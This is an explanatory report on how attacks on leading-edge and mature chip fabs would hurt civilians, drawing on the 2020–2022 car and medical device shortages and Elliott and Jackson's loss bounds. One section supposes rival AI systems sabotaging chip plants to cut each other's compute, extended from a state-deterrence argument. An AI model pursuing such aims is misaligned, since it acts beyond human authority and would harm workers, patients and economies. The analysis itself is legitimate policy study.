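# Civilian consequences of attacks on leading-edge and mature-node chip production

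## Leading-edge and mature chips, and what each is used for

Semiconductor chips are small pieces of silicon that carry electronic circuits. They do the computing in phones and data centres, and control car brakes, hospital pumps and the equipment that protects power grids. More than 300 industries depend on them, according to *Vision for Success* (2023), a plan by NIST, the US agency that runs the country's chip subsidies.

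A few costly plants make the most advanced chips, and governments have long worried about the consequences if a war or an accident closed some of them. AI systems run on these chips, so the plants could also become targets for anyone who wants to hold back a rival's AI. Most chips in civilian products, however, come from older production lines, so the harm to civilians would depend on which lines stop and on what the damaged plants share with the rest of the industry.

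### How a fab makes a chip

A fab is a factory that makes chips by building up circuits in layers on wafers, which are thin discs of silicon. Machines lay a thin film on the wafer and cover it with a light-sensitive coating. A lithography machine then projects a pattern onto the coating, and chemicals etch the pattern into the film. The fab repeats this cycle many times, until the transistors (the tiny switches that do the computing) and the wires between them are complete.

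The whole sequence can take up to 1,400 steps, according to *Nanomodular Electronics* (Filler and Reinhardt, 2023), which proposes a different way of making circuits. Every step acts on the same wafer, so one bad step can ruin all the chips on it. The sequence also has no natural break at which a second factory could take over a half-built circuit. Once the circuits are built, other plants may cut up the wafer, test the chips and seal them in protective packages. Equipment and materials come from many places, and unfinished chips often cross borders, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Semiconductor Fabrication Facilities Funded by the CHIPS Act* (2026).

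Lithography machines come in two main types. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes, print the finest layers of the newest chips. Deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines print the coarser layers of those chips and are used to make nearly all older types of chips.

Some companies, such as Texas Instruments, design chips and make them in their own fabs. Others design chips but pay a foundry to make them. The largest foundry is Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC). Because a foundry makes chips for many customers, if one plant closes, it can interrupt production at otherwise unrelated companies.

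### Where the line between leading-edge and mature falls

A process node is a generation of manufacturing technology. Its name is a length in nanometres (nm), and a smaller number means a newer generation, with more transistors in the same area and less power used for each calculation. The number once matched a real dimension of the transistor but no longer does. At the "5 nm" node, neighbouring transistor gates are about 51 nm apart.

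Mature nodes are usually defined as those of 28 nm and above, and leading-edge nodes as roughly 7 nm and below. *AI排擠成熟製程晶片產能 汽車製造業憂晶片荒重演衝擊車價* (林, 2026), a Taiwanese news report on car chips, also uses the 28 nm line. Official definitions differ in detail. The US rules that limit how subsidised chipmakers may expand abroad set the boundary for "legacy" processors at 28 nm, but for working memory they set it at 18 nm and measure a different feature of the chip (Morgan Lewis, *US Department of Commerce Finalizes National Security Guardrails for CHIPS Incentives Program*, 2023). *Statement A*, part of the US paperwork for subsidy applicants, defines leading-edge processor plants as those that use EUV machines for high-volume production. It puts a "current-generation" class between that group and 28 nm, so a 14 nm chip is neither leading-edge nor mature. TSMC printed its first 7 nm chips with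 DUV machines alone, so they would count as leading-edge by node size but not under *Statement A*.

The difficulty of moving production between leading-edge and mature nodes matters more for civilians than the exact border between them. Engineers must redesign a chip before a line at another node can make it, and a 5 nm fab cannot replace a lost supply of 90 nm power chips.

Leading-edge chips cost far more to make than mature ones. Filler and Reinhardt put the cost of a new 180 nm fab at about $100 million and that of a new 5 nm fab at about $10 billion. They cite manufacturing costs of $411 for a 90 nm wafer and $4,235 for a 5 nm one. Leading-edge chips still earn most of the industry's profit, because data centres and armed forces pay a premium for them. Few companies can afford to compete at the leading edge, so there are few leading-edge plants.

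Mature fabs are cheaper and more numerous than leading-edge ones, but they are hard to replace. Filler and Reinhardt note that nearly all the machines ever built for older nodes are still in use, and that used ones are expensive because owners seldom sell. According to the Congressional Research Service, about 59% of the US subsidies awarded by January 2025 went to leading-edge processors, 20% to leading-edge memory, and 10% to current-generation and mature chips together. TSMC also makes mature chips, but its chairman, C.C. Wei, said in July 2026 that it would expand their production only to a limited extent, mainly in Japan and Germany (Liu, 2026, *TSMC limits mature-node expansion and eases pressure on PMIC suppliers*).

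### A car, an infusion pump, a grid relay and a phone

Four products show how the two groups of chips divide the work. The table gives typical designs; individual models vary.

| Product | Mature-node chips | Leading-edge chips |
|---|---|---|
| Car | Microcontrollers for engine, brakes and doors; sensors; power chips; discretes | Driver-assistance computer in some models |
| Infusion pump | Microcontroller; motor driver; pressure and air-bubble sensing; battery management | Usually none |
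| Grid relay | Converters that measure current and voltage; microcontroller or signal processor; power supply | Usually none |
| Phone | Power management; touch, audio and display control; much of the radio | Main processor |

The car has by far the most chips of the four. US companies that answered a government survey in 2024 reported an average of over 1,700 per car, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Public Report on the Use of Mature-Node Semiconductors*. Many are microcontrollers, small computers on a single chip that each do a narrow job, such as raising a window or timing the fuel injection. Automotive microcontrollers are typically made at 40 nm or above. Others are discretes, such as a diode or a single transistor. The Dutch company Nexperia sells many of these for a few cents each, as 钛媒体's *汽车芯片再次告急，这次是晶圆厂不想生产了* notes. A carmaker that lacks even one cheap part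 may be unable to finish the car.

A car with a driver-assistance computer needs leading-edge chips as well as mature ones. The computer has to interpret camera images as the car moves, which takes far more computing than controlling a door lock. Mobileye's EyeQ5, a processor for this purpose, is a 7 nm chip.

An infusion pump feeds a drug or fluid into a patient's vein at a set rate. Its microcontroller regulates the motor and sounds an alarm if the line blocks or air gets in. These tasks need little computing power, and chips made at 40 to 180 nm nodes handle them well. A newer node would not benefit the hospital, and the manufacturer would have to prove again that the redesigned pump is safe.

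A protective relay on the power grid measures current and voltage on a line and signals a circuit breaker to open when it detects a fault. Utilities expect a relay to stay in service for fifteen years or more, so relay makers favour chips that have a long track record and that suppliers have promised to keep making for many years. Most of these are mature-node chips.

A phone's main processor is a leading-edge chip. TSMC and Samsung began making 5 nm phone processors in volume in 2020, and newer models use even smaller nodes. But the processor cannot work without a chip that regulates its power, and the phone needs other chips to run the screen and microphone. Many of these supporting chips are made on mature lines. A phone factory would have to stop production if it lost its supply of either leading-edge or mature chips.

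AI hardware also needs both leading-edge and mature chips. *Mature-node chip scramble may persist through 2028* (Liu, 2026) reported in September that the mature chips used around AI processors have become scarce too. An attack on mature production would therefore also slow the building of AI data centres, so an attacker's targets do not divide cleanly into "AI chips" and "civilian chips".

Even the companies that make these products have difficulty establishing the exact process nodes of the chips inside them. One company told the Bureau of Industry and Security that its records may not include the process node of the parts it buys. About 44% of the companies in the survey could not determine whether their products contained chips from Chinese-owned foundries. Chips often have no visible mark of origin, and they pass through distributors and subcontractors between the fab and the final manufacturer.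 After an attack, many manufacturers would not immediately know which of their products were at risk.

Some would also find no other supplier. US chip suppliers told the Bureau that no other foundry was available for 31% of the chips that Chinese-owned foundries made for them. That figure covers a small and particular part of the market, but it shows that an old technology can still have a sole supplier.

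### Why rival AI systems might attack leading-edge plants

Attacks on chip plants by AI systems in conflict are hypothetical, and the closest published argument concerns states. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that if AI systems can do the work of skilled people, a country's power will depend on how capable its AI is and how many chips it has to run it. A state that saw a rival nearing a decisive lead would feel threatened, because the rival might either use the new system to dominate others or lose control of it. Hendrycks and colleagues expect the threatened state to sabotage the project rather than wait.

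They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and believe it already describes relations between the leading AI powers. They mostly discuss data centres and AI training, but they include chip fabs among the possible targets of covert sabotage. They think physical attacks on data centres are probably unnecessary because quieter methods would be enough.

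Their argument is about states, and applying it to AI systems is an extrapolation. If AI systems came to pursue their own aims against one another, or if governments let them direct a conflict, each system would need chips to run on, and more chips would let it run more copies of itself. Cutting off an opponent's supply of new chips would therefore limit its growth. Leading-edge plants would be the obvious target because there are so few. According to NIST, all commercial production of leading-edge processors was in East Asia in early 2023, mostly in Taiwan. TSMC has since been building plants in Arizona.

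*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) raises doubts about how long a standoff based on sabotage could last. Rivals must be able to see how far each other's projects have come and to disrupt them. Security therefore has to keep AI models from terrorists and other non-state groups while still letting rival governments get in. These conditions probably hold while the most advanced AI needs many thousands of specialised chips. If it needed far fewer, projects would be easier to hide, new chip production would matter less, and fabs would be less valuable targets.

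### Would destroying the plants achieve much?

An attacker might prefer to capture a fab rather than destroy it. If chips are the basis of power, a working plant is worth more than a ruined one, which is a serious reason to doubt that anyone would choose destruction. Capture would spare the buildings and perhaps the people in them, but customers could still face a stoppage. The fab would need spare parts, chemicals and engineers from abroad, and the countries that provide them could refuse. The side about to lose the plant might also prefer to disable it rather than hand it over.

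The other objection is that destroying fabs would leave the chips already in a rival's data centres running. How much this matters depends on how fast the stock of chips is growing. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, estimated in its *Data Insights* series in October 2026 that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter doubles about every nine months.

If this growth has been steady and nobody has retired any chips, the total sold to date also doubles every nine months. Twelve months ago it was 2^(−12/9) of today's level, or about 40%, so about 60% of the world's AI computing power is less than a year old.

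Two other Epoch AI estimates give similar results. In November, the group found that total computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold in a year, which puts the share of new chips at 62%. *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that the stock tripled during 2025, which implies 67%. All of these figures rest on estimates of chip sales, so they are not fully independent checks. Retirements would raise the share, because the oldest chips would leave first. Slower growth would lower it, to 50% if the doubling time were twelve months. Epoch AI sees some signs that growth is slowing further, but they are not statistically significant.

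An attack that ended all new production would thus stop the stock of AI chips from growing but would not reduce it. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reported that the stock had passed the equivalent of 15 million Nvidia H100 processors by January 2026. It has grown a great deal since. In a conflict that lasted weeks, the attack would have almost no effect on a rival's AI. After nine months, however, the world would have half the AI computing power it would have had if the earlier trend had continued, and after two years about 16%.

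If both sides buy chips from the same plants, an attack on those plants is more plausible from the side that already holds more chips. Both sides would lose their future supply, so that side would keep its lead, while a side that was catching up would lose its means of doing so. Civilians could feel the shortage well before the attack had much effect on the opponent, because car factories and pump makers need new chips every week and can't use the ones in data centres.

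### Four routes to civilian harm

Attacks on chip production harm civilians most directly by causing shortages. When a plant stops, its customers use up their stocks and then stop making the products that need its chips. Recent shortages cut production of cars, consumer electronics and medical devices, according to NIST. The loss lasts until buyers find another supplier or change the design, which takes time because they must test the new part in the product before they can rely on it. Depending on the product, the harm ranges from the inconvenience of a delayed phone to the possible rationing of treatment at a hospital that cannot get pumps.

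Civilians can also lose access to chips even when the plants that make them are undamaged, because those plants give their capacity to customers who pay more. This is already happening without any attack. Claims Journal's *Chipmakers Warn AI Demand Is Creating Bottlenecks in Automotive Supply Chain* (2026) reported that Nexperia was "totally oversubscribed" in November 2026 as suppliers shifted capacity towards AI data centres. *MCU lead times stretch, but industry holds the line* (Liu, 2026) reported that delivery times had already lengthened by July for microcontrollers, which are widely used in medical devices and factory equipment. By September the wait for microcontrollers from STMicroelectronics, a large European maker, had reportedly passed a year, and *STMicro lead times top 1 year, boosting Taiwan chip makers* (Liu, 2026) described severe shortages in industrial control.

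An attack could reduce this diversion or worsen it. If leading-edge plants were knocked out, fewer AI servers would be built, so demand for the mature chips they use would fall and some capacity might return to carmakers and device makers. But governments and AI companies might instead buy up the remaining production at prices that a maker of hospital pumps could not match.

Damage at the leading edge could spread furthest through a third route, the scarce inputs that all fabs share. Fabs of every generation need silicon wafers, very pure gases and chemicals, and machines that only a few companies can build and repair. A supplier attacked for its role in making AI chips may also serve mature fabs. DUV lithography machines are the clearest example, since both leading-edge and mature plants depend on them. If such a supplier failed, undamaged fabs on other continents could slow down once their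 stocks and spare parts ran out.

Finally, an attack can harm people in and around the plant. Chip production uses toxic and flammable substances, and an explosion or leak can kill workers and expose neighbours within minutes. The danger is similar at leading-edge and mature fabs because they use many of the same chemicals. Hendrycks and colleagues advise governments to put large AI data centres in remote areas, so that an attack on one would not endanger a city. This would be very difficult for chip plants, because the clusters that NIST wants to build need a large skilled workforce, nearby suppliers and their own chemical processing, which places thousands of people near the target.

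## The 2020–2022 shortage: how missing chips stopped car production

From late 2020 until 2023, carmakers on several continents stopped assembly lines because they lacked chips, some of which normally cost a few cents. Nobody had attacked a fab, and most fabs were running close to full capacity. The shortage is the best evidence so far of how losing mature-node chips affects civilians. It also led economists to work out why losing a cheap part can cost so much more than the part itself.

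### From cancelled orders to idle assembly lines

In March 2020 the pandemic closed car factories. Carmakers expected sales to stay weak and cut their chip orders sharply. Meanwhile, people working and studying at home were buying laptops and other electronics, and chipmakers gave the freed capacity to electronics makers. The Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago's *Why the Automotive Chip Crisis Isn't Over (Yet)* (2022) describes this common account as accurate but incomplete.

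Car sales recovered sooner than the industry had expected, and US plants were back at their 2019 output by July 2020. Chips normally took three to four months from order to shipment, according to S&P Global Mobility's *The semiconductor shortage is – mostly – over for the auto industry* (2023), so the chip orders that carmakers had cancelled in the spring were for parts they would need from late summer onwards. US car production began to fall again in November.

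By then the fabs had little room for new orders. They ran at over 90% of capacity from the second quarter of 2020 through 2021, according to the US Department of Commerce's *Results from Semiconductor Supply Chain Request for Information* (2022). That is a very high rate for machines that need regular maintenance. The wait for chips grew to a year or longer, so many of the chips that reached car factories in 2022 had been ordered in 2021.

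Carmakers needed more than their old share of capacity because each car now used more chips. The Chicago Fed notes that the average number per vehicle doubled between 2017 and 2021, as manufacturers added safety features, screens and electric drive. The car industry was also a fairly small customer, with about 8.6% of the world chip market in 2021. It was the dominant buyer of some analog chips (which handle continuous signals such as voltage or sound) but had little bargaining power for many other types of chips.

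A series of disruptions then removed supply that nobody could replace. In early 2021 a cold spell stopped plants in Texas, and a fire closed part of a Japanese plant owned by Renesas, a major supplier of car chips. Taiwan had a severe drought. In June a lockdown in Malaysia interrupted the packaging and testing of finished chips. According to S&P Global Mobility, shortages before the pandemic usually involved one type of component or one supplier, and the suppliers' own staff nearly always contained them. In 2021 almost all suppliers were short at once. The same damage to a fab does more harm when the rest of the industry has no spare capacity, so an attack would be worse during a boom in chip demand.

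The stoppages were worst in the third quarter of 2021. Toyota planned to cut its worldwide output by 40% in September, and General Motors halted nearly all its North American plants for a week or two. Ford parked thousands of unfinished vehicles at a racetrack in Kentucky while it waited for chips. Opel closed its plant in Eisenach, Germany, until the following year and temporarily laid off 1,300 workers. US production did not return to its 2019 level until August 2022.

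Early forecasts underestimated how long the shortage would last. In July 2021, the best guess in the Cleveland Fed's *Semiconductor Shortages and Vehicle Production and Prices* (2021) was that the shortage and its effect on new car prices would subside in six to nine months. S&P Global Mobility did not declare the shortage mostly over until two years later. Early predictions of how soon production would recover from an attack would also deserve caution.

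### Why chipmakers built few new mature fabs

While customers faced a year-long queue, chipmakers increased their investment. Their trade association expected them to spend nearly $150 billion in 2021; their previous annual spending had never exceeded $115 billion. But most of the big new plants were for leading-edge chips. Analysts cited by the Chicago Fed estimated that mature capacity was growing by 2% a year, compared with over 10% for the industry as a whole.

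A new fab can take three to five years to start operating, and its owner must then recover the cost from chip sales, which is much harder with microcontrollers than with expensive processors. Geopolitical Futures' *Chip Manufacturing and Cars* explains that chipmakers also worried that new plants would open just as demand fell and then stand idle. The worry was reasonable, since demand for phones and personal computers had cooled by mid-2023. The US subsidy law of 2022 did little to make mature-node fabs a better investment, because it reserved only $2 billion of its $52 billion for mature technology.

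Equipment was another obstacle. Machines for making older types of chips were already hard to get before 2020, according to the US Department of Commerce. IHS Markit, a data firm now part of S&P Global, found that during the shortage, equipment makers could not build enough chip-production machines because they too lacked chips.

Carmakers could not avoid the shortage by switching to newer chips. A chip in a car has to work at temperatures from −40°C to 150°C and withstand years of vibration and dirt. A carmaker typically builds a model for seven to nine years and then needs spare parts for at least ten more. Before it uses a chip from a different supplier, or even from another of the same supplier's plants, it has to repeat its tests. This requalification is costly and can take months, and each company must do it for each product. For many analog, power and discrete parts, a newer node would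 also have little benefit.

Demand therefore stayed on the old production lines. The nodes at which the Commerce Department's respondents had the most trouble were all mature. They included 40, 90, 150, 180 and 250 nm for microcontrollers, 40 to 800 nm for analog chips, and 65 to 180 nm for optoelectronic chips, which sense or emit light. Destroying every 5 nm production line in the world in 2021 would not have directly removed any of these chips.

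### Low stocks and duplicate orders

Manufacturers had few chips in reserve when deliveries failed. The US Department of Commerce asked chip users how much stock they held of the chips that were hardest to get. The median fell from 40 days' supply in 2019 to less than five days in 2021. The sample was small, at 25 companies with data up to September 2021, according to Knight in *US Commerce Department report highlights alarming chip inventory levels*. Stocks of other chips were probably larger, but a factory needs all its parts, so production stops when the scarcest one runs out.

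If a chip plant closes for three weeks, a car factory with 40 days of chips in stock can keep working through the closure, provided that deliveries resume promptly, while a factory with five days of stock stands idle for about 16 days. The Commerce Department warned that a local accident in Asia could in this way lead to workers being sent home in the United States.

Duplicate orders made the queue longer and real demand harder to judge. If a buyer needs 100 chips and expects to receive only half of what it orders, it has reason to order 200, or to order 100 from each of two suppliers and cancel one order later. Chipmakers then receive orders for twice as many chips as buyers need. They may send chips to the customers who exaggerated most, while a factory that ordered only what it needed runs out. They also become less willing to build new capacity, because they cannot tell how many orders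 will remain when the plant opens.

The size of this effect is uncertain. The Commerce Department published no count of duplicate orders, but it found that producers often lacked a clear view of demand. It also found that buyers' median demand was as much as 17% higher in 2021 than in 2019, without a matching rise in supply. Some of that increase may have come from precautionary buying. After an attack on a large plant, buyers would probably start hoarding on the day of the news, weeks before the missing chips would have reached them. Shortages could then appear in industries that had never bought from the damaged plant.

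### How many vehicles went unbuilt

S&P Global Mobility estimates that the chip shortage reduced world production of cars and other light vehicles by more than 9.5 million in 2021, another 3 million in 2022 and about 524,000 in the first half of 2023, or roughly 13 million in all. For comparison, the world built about 88 million light vehicles in 2019. The firm compared carmakers' announcements with its own estimates of what they had planned to build at the time. This method separates the effect of chips from other causes better than the alternatives do, but it relies on the carmakers' own explanations and on plans that may have been too optimistic.

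The loss is much larger when measured against 2019 output. The Chicago Fed reports that, by this measure, the world would build over 35 million fewer vehicles from 2020 through 2022. That total includes the lockdowns of 2020, when production fell by 16%, or some 14 million vehicles. The other 21 million or so were for 2021 and 2022, compared with the 12.5 million that S&P Global Mobility attributes to chips. The difference reflects weaker demand in some places, a lack of workers and a lack of other parts, which became a bigger problem in 2022.

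Evertiq's *Missing chips cost EUR 100 billion to the European auto sector* reports that economists at the insurer Allianz put the worldwide loss between these two figures, at about 18 million vehicles, and Europe's financial loss at about €100 billion over 2021 and 2022. For North America alone, the Congressional Research Service's *Semiconductor Shortage Constrains Vehicle Production* (2021) cites a loss of 2.3 million vehicles in 2021, which the consulting firm AutoForecast Solutions calculated from plant shutdowns.

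Some widely quoted figures are changes in forecasts. In August 2021 IHS Markit expected the world to build 80.8 million vehicles that year. By mid-September it had cut that figure by 5 million, partly because of the lockdown in Malaysia (Reuters, 2021). Another forecaster, LMC Automotive, lowered its forecast by more than 8 million between the second and third quarters, according to MarkLines' *Global Top 10 OEMs Production Forecast (Q3 2021)* (2021). These revisions leave out any losses the forecasters had already expected, so they are not estimates of total lost production.

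An estimate of 12 to 18 million vehicles in lost production seems reasonable. Most of this loss was permanent. S&P Global Mobility saw little chance that the industry would make up the missing production. It had forecast that annual vehicle sales would first reach 100 million in 2022, but it moved that date to after 2030, though chips were only one of the reasons.

Carmakers put the chips they had into their more profitable models and offered fewer discounts, and some earned higher profits on fewer cars. The shortage did more harm to laid-off workers and to people who needed an affordable car. Many of those buyers turned to used cars, whose prices rose fastest.

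### Effects on prices and economic output

By late 2021, US used car prices were 26.4% higher than a year before, and new car prices were 9.8% higher. The Washington think tank CEPR (2021) calculated that used cars had added 0.9 percentage points to the inflation rate and new cars 0.4 points. In December the annual rise for used cars reached 37.3%, which accounted for 1.03 points of the 7.0% overall inflation rate, according to CEPR's *Are Used Car Prices Bankrupting Workers?*. Each contribution is the price rise multiplied by the item's weight in the price index. These figures don't measure how much of the rise in car prices came from the chip shortage.

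Some of the rise in vehicle prices certainly had causes other than the chip shortage. Government payments to households and loans to small businesses had given Americans more money to spend on cars. Central Banking's *US fiscal stimulus boosted vehicle price pressures* reports that Federal Reserve researchers linked the resulting strong sales to an increase of 1.3 percentage points in vehicle price inflation, or about 20%.

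In *Motor vehicle sector*, De Santis, Di Sano and colleagues (2022) tried to separate the causes statistically for the euro area. They used data from 1999 to 2022 on car output, car prices, energy prices and suppliers' delivery times, and looked at how these moved together. Prices and output both rise when buyers want more cars, whereas missing parts raise prices, reduce output and delay deliveries. They concluded that without supply disruptions and higher energy costs, car prices would have risen less than half as much as they did. The supply disruptions include transport problems as well as chip shortages, so the share due to chips alone must be smaller.

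According to the same work, vehicle output in the euro area fell by 30.4% between June 2018 and August 2022. About a third of the fall came before the pandemic, when stricter emissions tests and uncertainty about new rules were holding back sales, so blaming chips for the whole decline would greatly exaggerate their effect.

The effect on total output was clearest in the United States in the third quarter of 2021, when motor vehicle production fell at an annual rate of 41.6%, according to Lincoln Daily News' *Delta variant, shortages severely restrict U.S. economic growth in third quarter*. Production fell about 13% in the quarter itself, and the annual rate is the total fall if that continued for four quarters.

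According to the same report, motor vehicles cut 2.39 percentage points from economic growth. Bloomberg specifies that this figure refers to consumer spending on cars, which dropped partly because dealers had so few to sell. The direct effect of lost production was smaller. Without motor vehicle output, the economy would have grown at an annual rate of 3.5% instead of about 2%, a difference of 1.5 points. Since these are also annual rates, the loss was roughly 0.4% of the quarter's output. That is a large loss from a parts shortage in one industry, but far from an economic collapse.

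*A systematic Approach to constructing a Chance-and-Risk Matrix for Semiconductor Supply Chains* (2026) cites estimates of hundreds of billions of dollars in lost output worldwide between 2020 and 2023. That is the same order of magnitude as a year of global chip sales, which were about $500 billion in 2024, even though fabs kept running during the shortage and only some types of chip were scarce.

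### Elliott and Jackson's model

*Supply Chain Disruptions, the Structure of Production Networks* (Elliott and Jackson, 2025) explains how a shortage of such a cheap input can cause such a large loss. It models the economy as a network of producers, each of which needs fixed amounts of labour and other inputs for every unit of output. Some producers make inputs for others, and some make final goods for consumers.

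The model separates the effects of a shortage by how much time has passed. In the short run, a company cannot change its suppliers, its contracts or the way it makes its products. Later, prices begin to change and scarce goods go to new buyers. In the long run, workers also move to the industries that need them, and eventually companies change how they make their products. Most earlier models assume that prices have already adjusted, so they leave out the period when factories stand idle.

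To find the short-run loss, Elliott and Jackson begin with the normal flow of goods and follow a disruption through the network:

1. Reduce the output of the damaged producers by the share they have lost, for example 10%.
2. Reduce deliveries to all their customers by the same 10%. Nobody gets priority.
3. For each customer, find the input that has fallen furthest below its normal level. The customer's output falls by that percentage, since extra amounts of other inputs cannot replace the missing one.
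4. Reduce that customer's own deliveries in the same way, and repeat the calculation for the next producers in the chain.
5. Stop when nothing changes any more, and add up the value of the final goods that nobody could make.

Suppose a fab makes 10% fewer microcontrollers of a kind used in brake systems. The brake manufacturer has all the metal it needs but can finish only 90% of its usual output. The carmaker then builds 10% fewer cars, so some seats and tyres go unused and some workers are idle. If the carmaker also lacks 30% of the door controllers it needs, its output falls by 30%, not 40%, because the scarcest part limits production.

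This procedure leads to a simple upper bound. Let *s* be the share of the input that is lost, and *V* the yearly value of all final goods that need the input at any stage of their production. Then

short-run loss ≤ *s* × *V*

The formula does not include the input's price, so losing a five-cent part can cause as much damage as losing a $500 part if the same products need it.

The long-run loss depends on a different quantity, *C*, the amount that buyers spend on the input each year:

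long-run loss ≈ *s* × *C*

This is a version of Hulten's theorem (1978). Suppose chip production permanently becomes 5% less efficient. Given time, the economy can make about as many chips as before by putting roughly 5% more labour and materials into them. The loss is the additional cost, about 5% of the original spending on chips. The approximation works only for small changes, and it assumes that new workers and machines can restore production.

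Elliott and Jackson apply both formulas to the chip market, which they value at $500 billion. They estimate that about $5 trillion of final goods depend on chips.

| | Calculation | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Long run | 5% of $500 billion | $25 billion |
| Short run | 5% of $5 trillion | $250 billion |

The short-run loss is ten times as large because the final goods are worth ten times as much as the chips. The $5 trillion is a round figure, and the result changes in proportion to it. If the dependent goods were worth $3 trillion, the short-run loss would be at most $150 billion.

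Both loss figures assume a shortfall that lasts a year. If the same 5% were missing for only three months, the short-run limit would be about $62 billion. A complete halt to chip production for three months would remove a quarter of the year's supply and could cost up to $1.25 trillion, less the value of whatever manufacturers could still make from chips in stock.

The gap is wider for cars. S&P Global Mobility estimates that the average car contained $500 worth of chips in 2020. At that value, the 9.5 million vehicles lost in 2021 would have contained about $4.8 billion worth of chips. Assuming a price of $25,000 each, the vehicles would have been worth about $240 billion, 50 times as much. Most of the unfinished cars probably lacked only a few of their chips.

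The ratio is probably much lower for AI accelerators, because they account for a large part of the price of their servers. An attack on a mature fab could therefore stop production of many more dollars' worth of finished goods than an attack on a leading-edge fab, if the lost chips were worth the same. This comparison leaves out the value of the services that run on AI servers, which could be large.

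Carvalho and colleagues' study of the 2011 earthquake in Japan, cited by Elliott and Jackson, supports the idea that disruptions grow as they spread. Damage within the disaster area explains less than 0.1 percentage points of the fall in Japan's economic growth. Including the effects on customers and suppliers elsewhere brings the total to about 0.47 points.

Other studies suggest that companies that lose one input also use less of the others over a single quarter, as the model predicts, but begin to find substitutes over a year. Chips probably take longer to replace than most inputs because substitutes must be requalified, and the car industry's losses continued for more than two years.

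### Where the bound is too high, and where it fails

The bound applies the full loss to every product that needs the missing input, which overstates the damage if manufacturers have several suppliers. Suppose a carmaker buys half of its brake microcontrollers from a fab that loses 10% of its output and half from an undamaged fab. Its supply and production then fall by only 5%. Since the shortage, carmakers have begun to approve more than one supplier in advance, according to the Chicago Fed. Having two suppliers doesn't provide this protection if both use the same foundry.

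Alternative designs help in a similar way. If some pump makers use a different microcontroller, they can keep producing while their competitors wait, so the supply of pumps falls by less than the supply of the missing chip. In the short run, this protects consumers only to the extent that alternative products are already on the market.

Losses also shrink when scarce chips go to the most valuable uses. For example, carmakers and toymakers might use equal numbers of the same chip to make cars worth $900 billion and toys worth $100 billion. If 10% of the chips are missing and both industries share the shortage equally, the loss is $90 billion of cars and $10 billion of toys. If prices instead rise until toymakers absorb the whole shortage, car production continues as normal and toymakers lose 20% of their chips. The total loss is then $20 billion instead of $100 billion.

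Elliott and Jackson leave open how much of this reallocation happened in the chip shortage. Carmakers did move chips from cheap models to expensive ones. Moving them between industries was harder, because many car chips differ from those in phones, and consumer chips often do not meet the car industry's standards. If a chip has only one use, a higher price cannot divert any supply from other uses.

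The full loss does occur if all producers of an input lose the same share of their output and nobody has a design that avoids that input. This is more likely when production is concentrated, because if one country makes the entire supply of a chip, any event that stops production there affects every buyer. Loops in the supply network can have the same result, even where manufacturers have other suppliers. For example, a chip shortage can hold up the production of chip-making machines, which can then reduce chip output further.

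Actual losses can also exceed the bound, because it assumes that all customers share the shortage equally. In the example of cars and toys, suppose the toymakers had signed firmer contracts and received all their chips. Car production would then fall by 20%, and the loss would rise to $180 billion, almost twice the bound. Something like this happened in 2020, when electronics makers took capacity that carmakers soon needed back.

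Treating all chips as a single good is also misleading. By 2021 fabs were running at unusually high rates, so a calculation based on total chip supply would have predicted no loss. Car production still fell by about a tenth because particular microcontrollers and analog chips were missing. Estimating the effects of an attack would require knowing which types of chip the damaged plant made and which products cannot be made without them. The surveys of US companies show that many manufacturers lack that information about their own products.

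Finally, the model values goods at their market price, so a shortage that stops the production of cheap hospital equipment but not luxury cars counts as a small loss. Rising prices would tend to produce that outcome unless governments or chipmakers gave hospitals priority.

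## The 2020–2022 shortage in medical devices, power grids and phones

The chip shortage that idled car factories also delayed medical equipment, electricity meters and consumer electronics, whose makers buy many of the same mature-node chips as carmakers. In medicine, a late delivery can affect a patient's treatment. Most of the recorded harm fell on people and institutions waiting for new equipment, while machines already in use kept working.

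### Which medical devices arrived late

Deloitte's *How is the semiconductor shortage affecting medtech?* (Bradley and Murray, 2022) estimates that about half of all medical devices contain a chip. When Deloitte surveyed device makers in July 2021, most had enough chips in stock to avoid production delays. By its second survey, in April 2022, many had used up their stocks and had reduced or paused production. Almost 80% reported longer waits for chips, often of more than a year. The worst effects therefore reached device makers later than carmakers, whose worst quarter was the third of 2021.

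The chip shortage also delayed scanners and other imaging machines. At the start of 2022, Hologic, which makes mammography machines, expected the shortage to postpone $200 million of sales, according to the trade news site MedTech Dive. It later obtained more chips than expected, but some would not arrive until 2023. GE's healthcare sales fell 5% in the third quarter of 2021 but would have risen 4% if the company had filled all its orders, according to *GE's healthcare unit sales drop 5%* in Becker's Hospital Review.

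Not all of these delays came from missing chips. GE blamed supply problems in general. Stempniak reported in *Philips sees sales fall $400M below expectations amid global supply chain pressures* that Philips, which missed its sales expectations by that amount in late 2021, also had hospitals postponing installations. Some manufacturers quoted delivery times of 39 weeks. Many hospitals bought used machines instead, and one dealer in DOTmed's *Hospital equipment installs still feeling pandemic impact* said prices for used CT scanners had risen by up to 40%.

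The main record of ventilator and defibrillator shortages is a list kept by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). In July 2022 the FDA linked six entries to the chip shortage, according to MedTech Dive. Four were types of ventilator and two were types of automated external defibrillator, a portable device that can restart a heart. The FDA attributed the defibrillator shortage partly to higher demand and expected it to last for the rest of the year.

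The link to chips is weaker than it looks, because it is only a general footnote about the chip shortage. By December, the FDA's *Medical Device Shortages During the COVID-19 Public Health Emergency* (2022) included the same footnote beside tracheostomy tubes. These breathing tubes contain no chips, and their manufacturer lacked a type of silicone.

Infusion pumps and implants were not on the FDA's shortage list in December 2022, but their makers may still have had trouble getting chips, since a manufacturer can run short of parts without causing a national shortage of the device. Baxter, whose products include infusion pumps, was redesigning some of its circuit boards in 2022, and the US trade group AdvaMed lists pacemakers and orthopaedic implants among the products that depend on chips.

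### Sleep apnoea machines

The best-documented case involves people with sleep apnoea, whose airway collapses while they sleep. Many use a continuous positive airway pressure (CPAP) machine, which holds the airway open with a stream of air. In June 2021 Philips recalled about 5 million CPAP machines and portable ventilators after users complained of problems such as black debris in the air path, according to *Veterans Health Administration response to 2021 recall of Philips Respironics devices*. Its competitor ResMed then received far more orders than it could fill.

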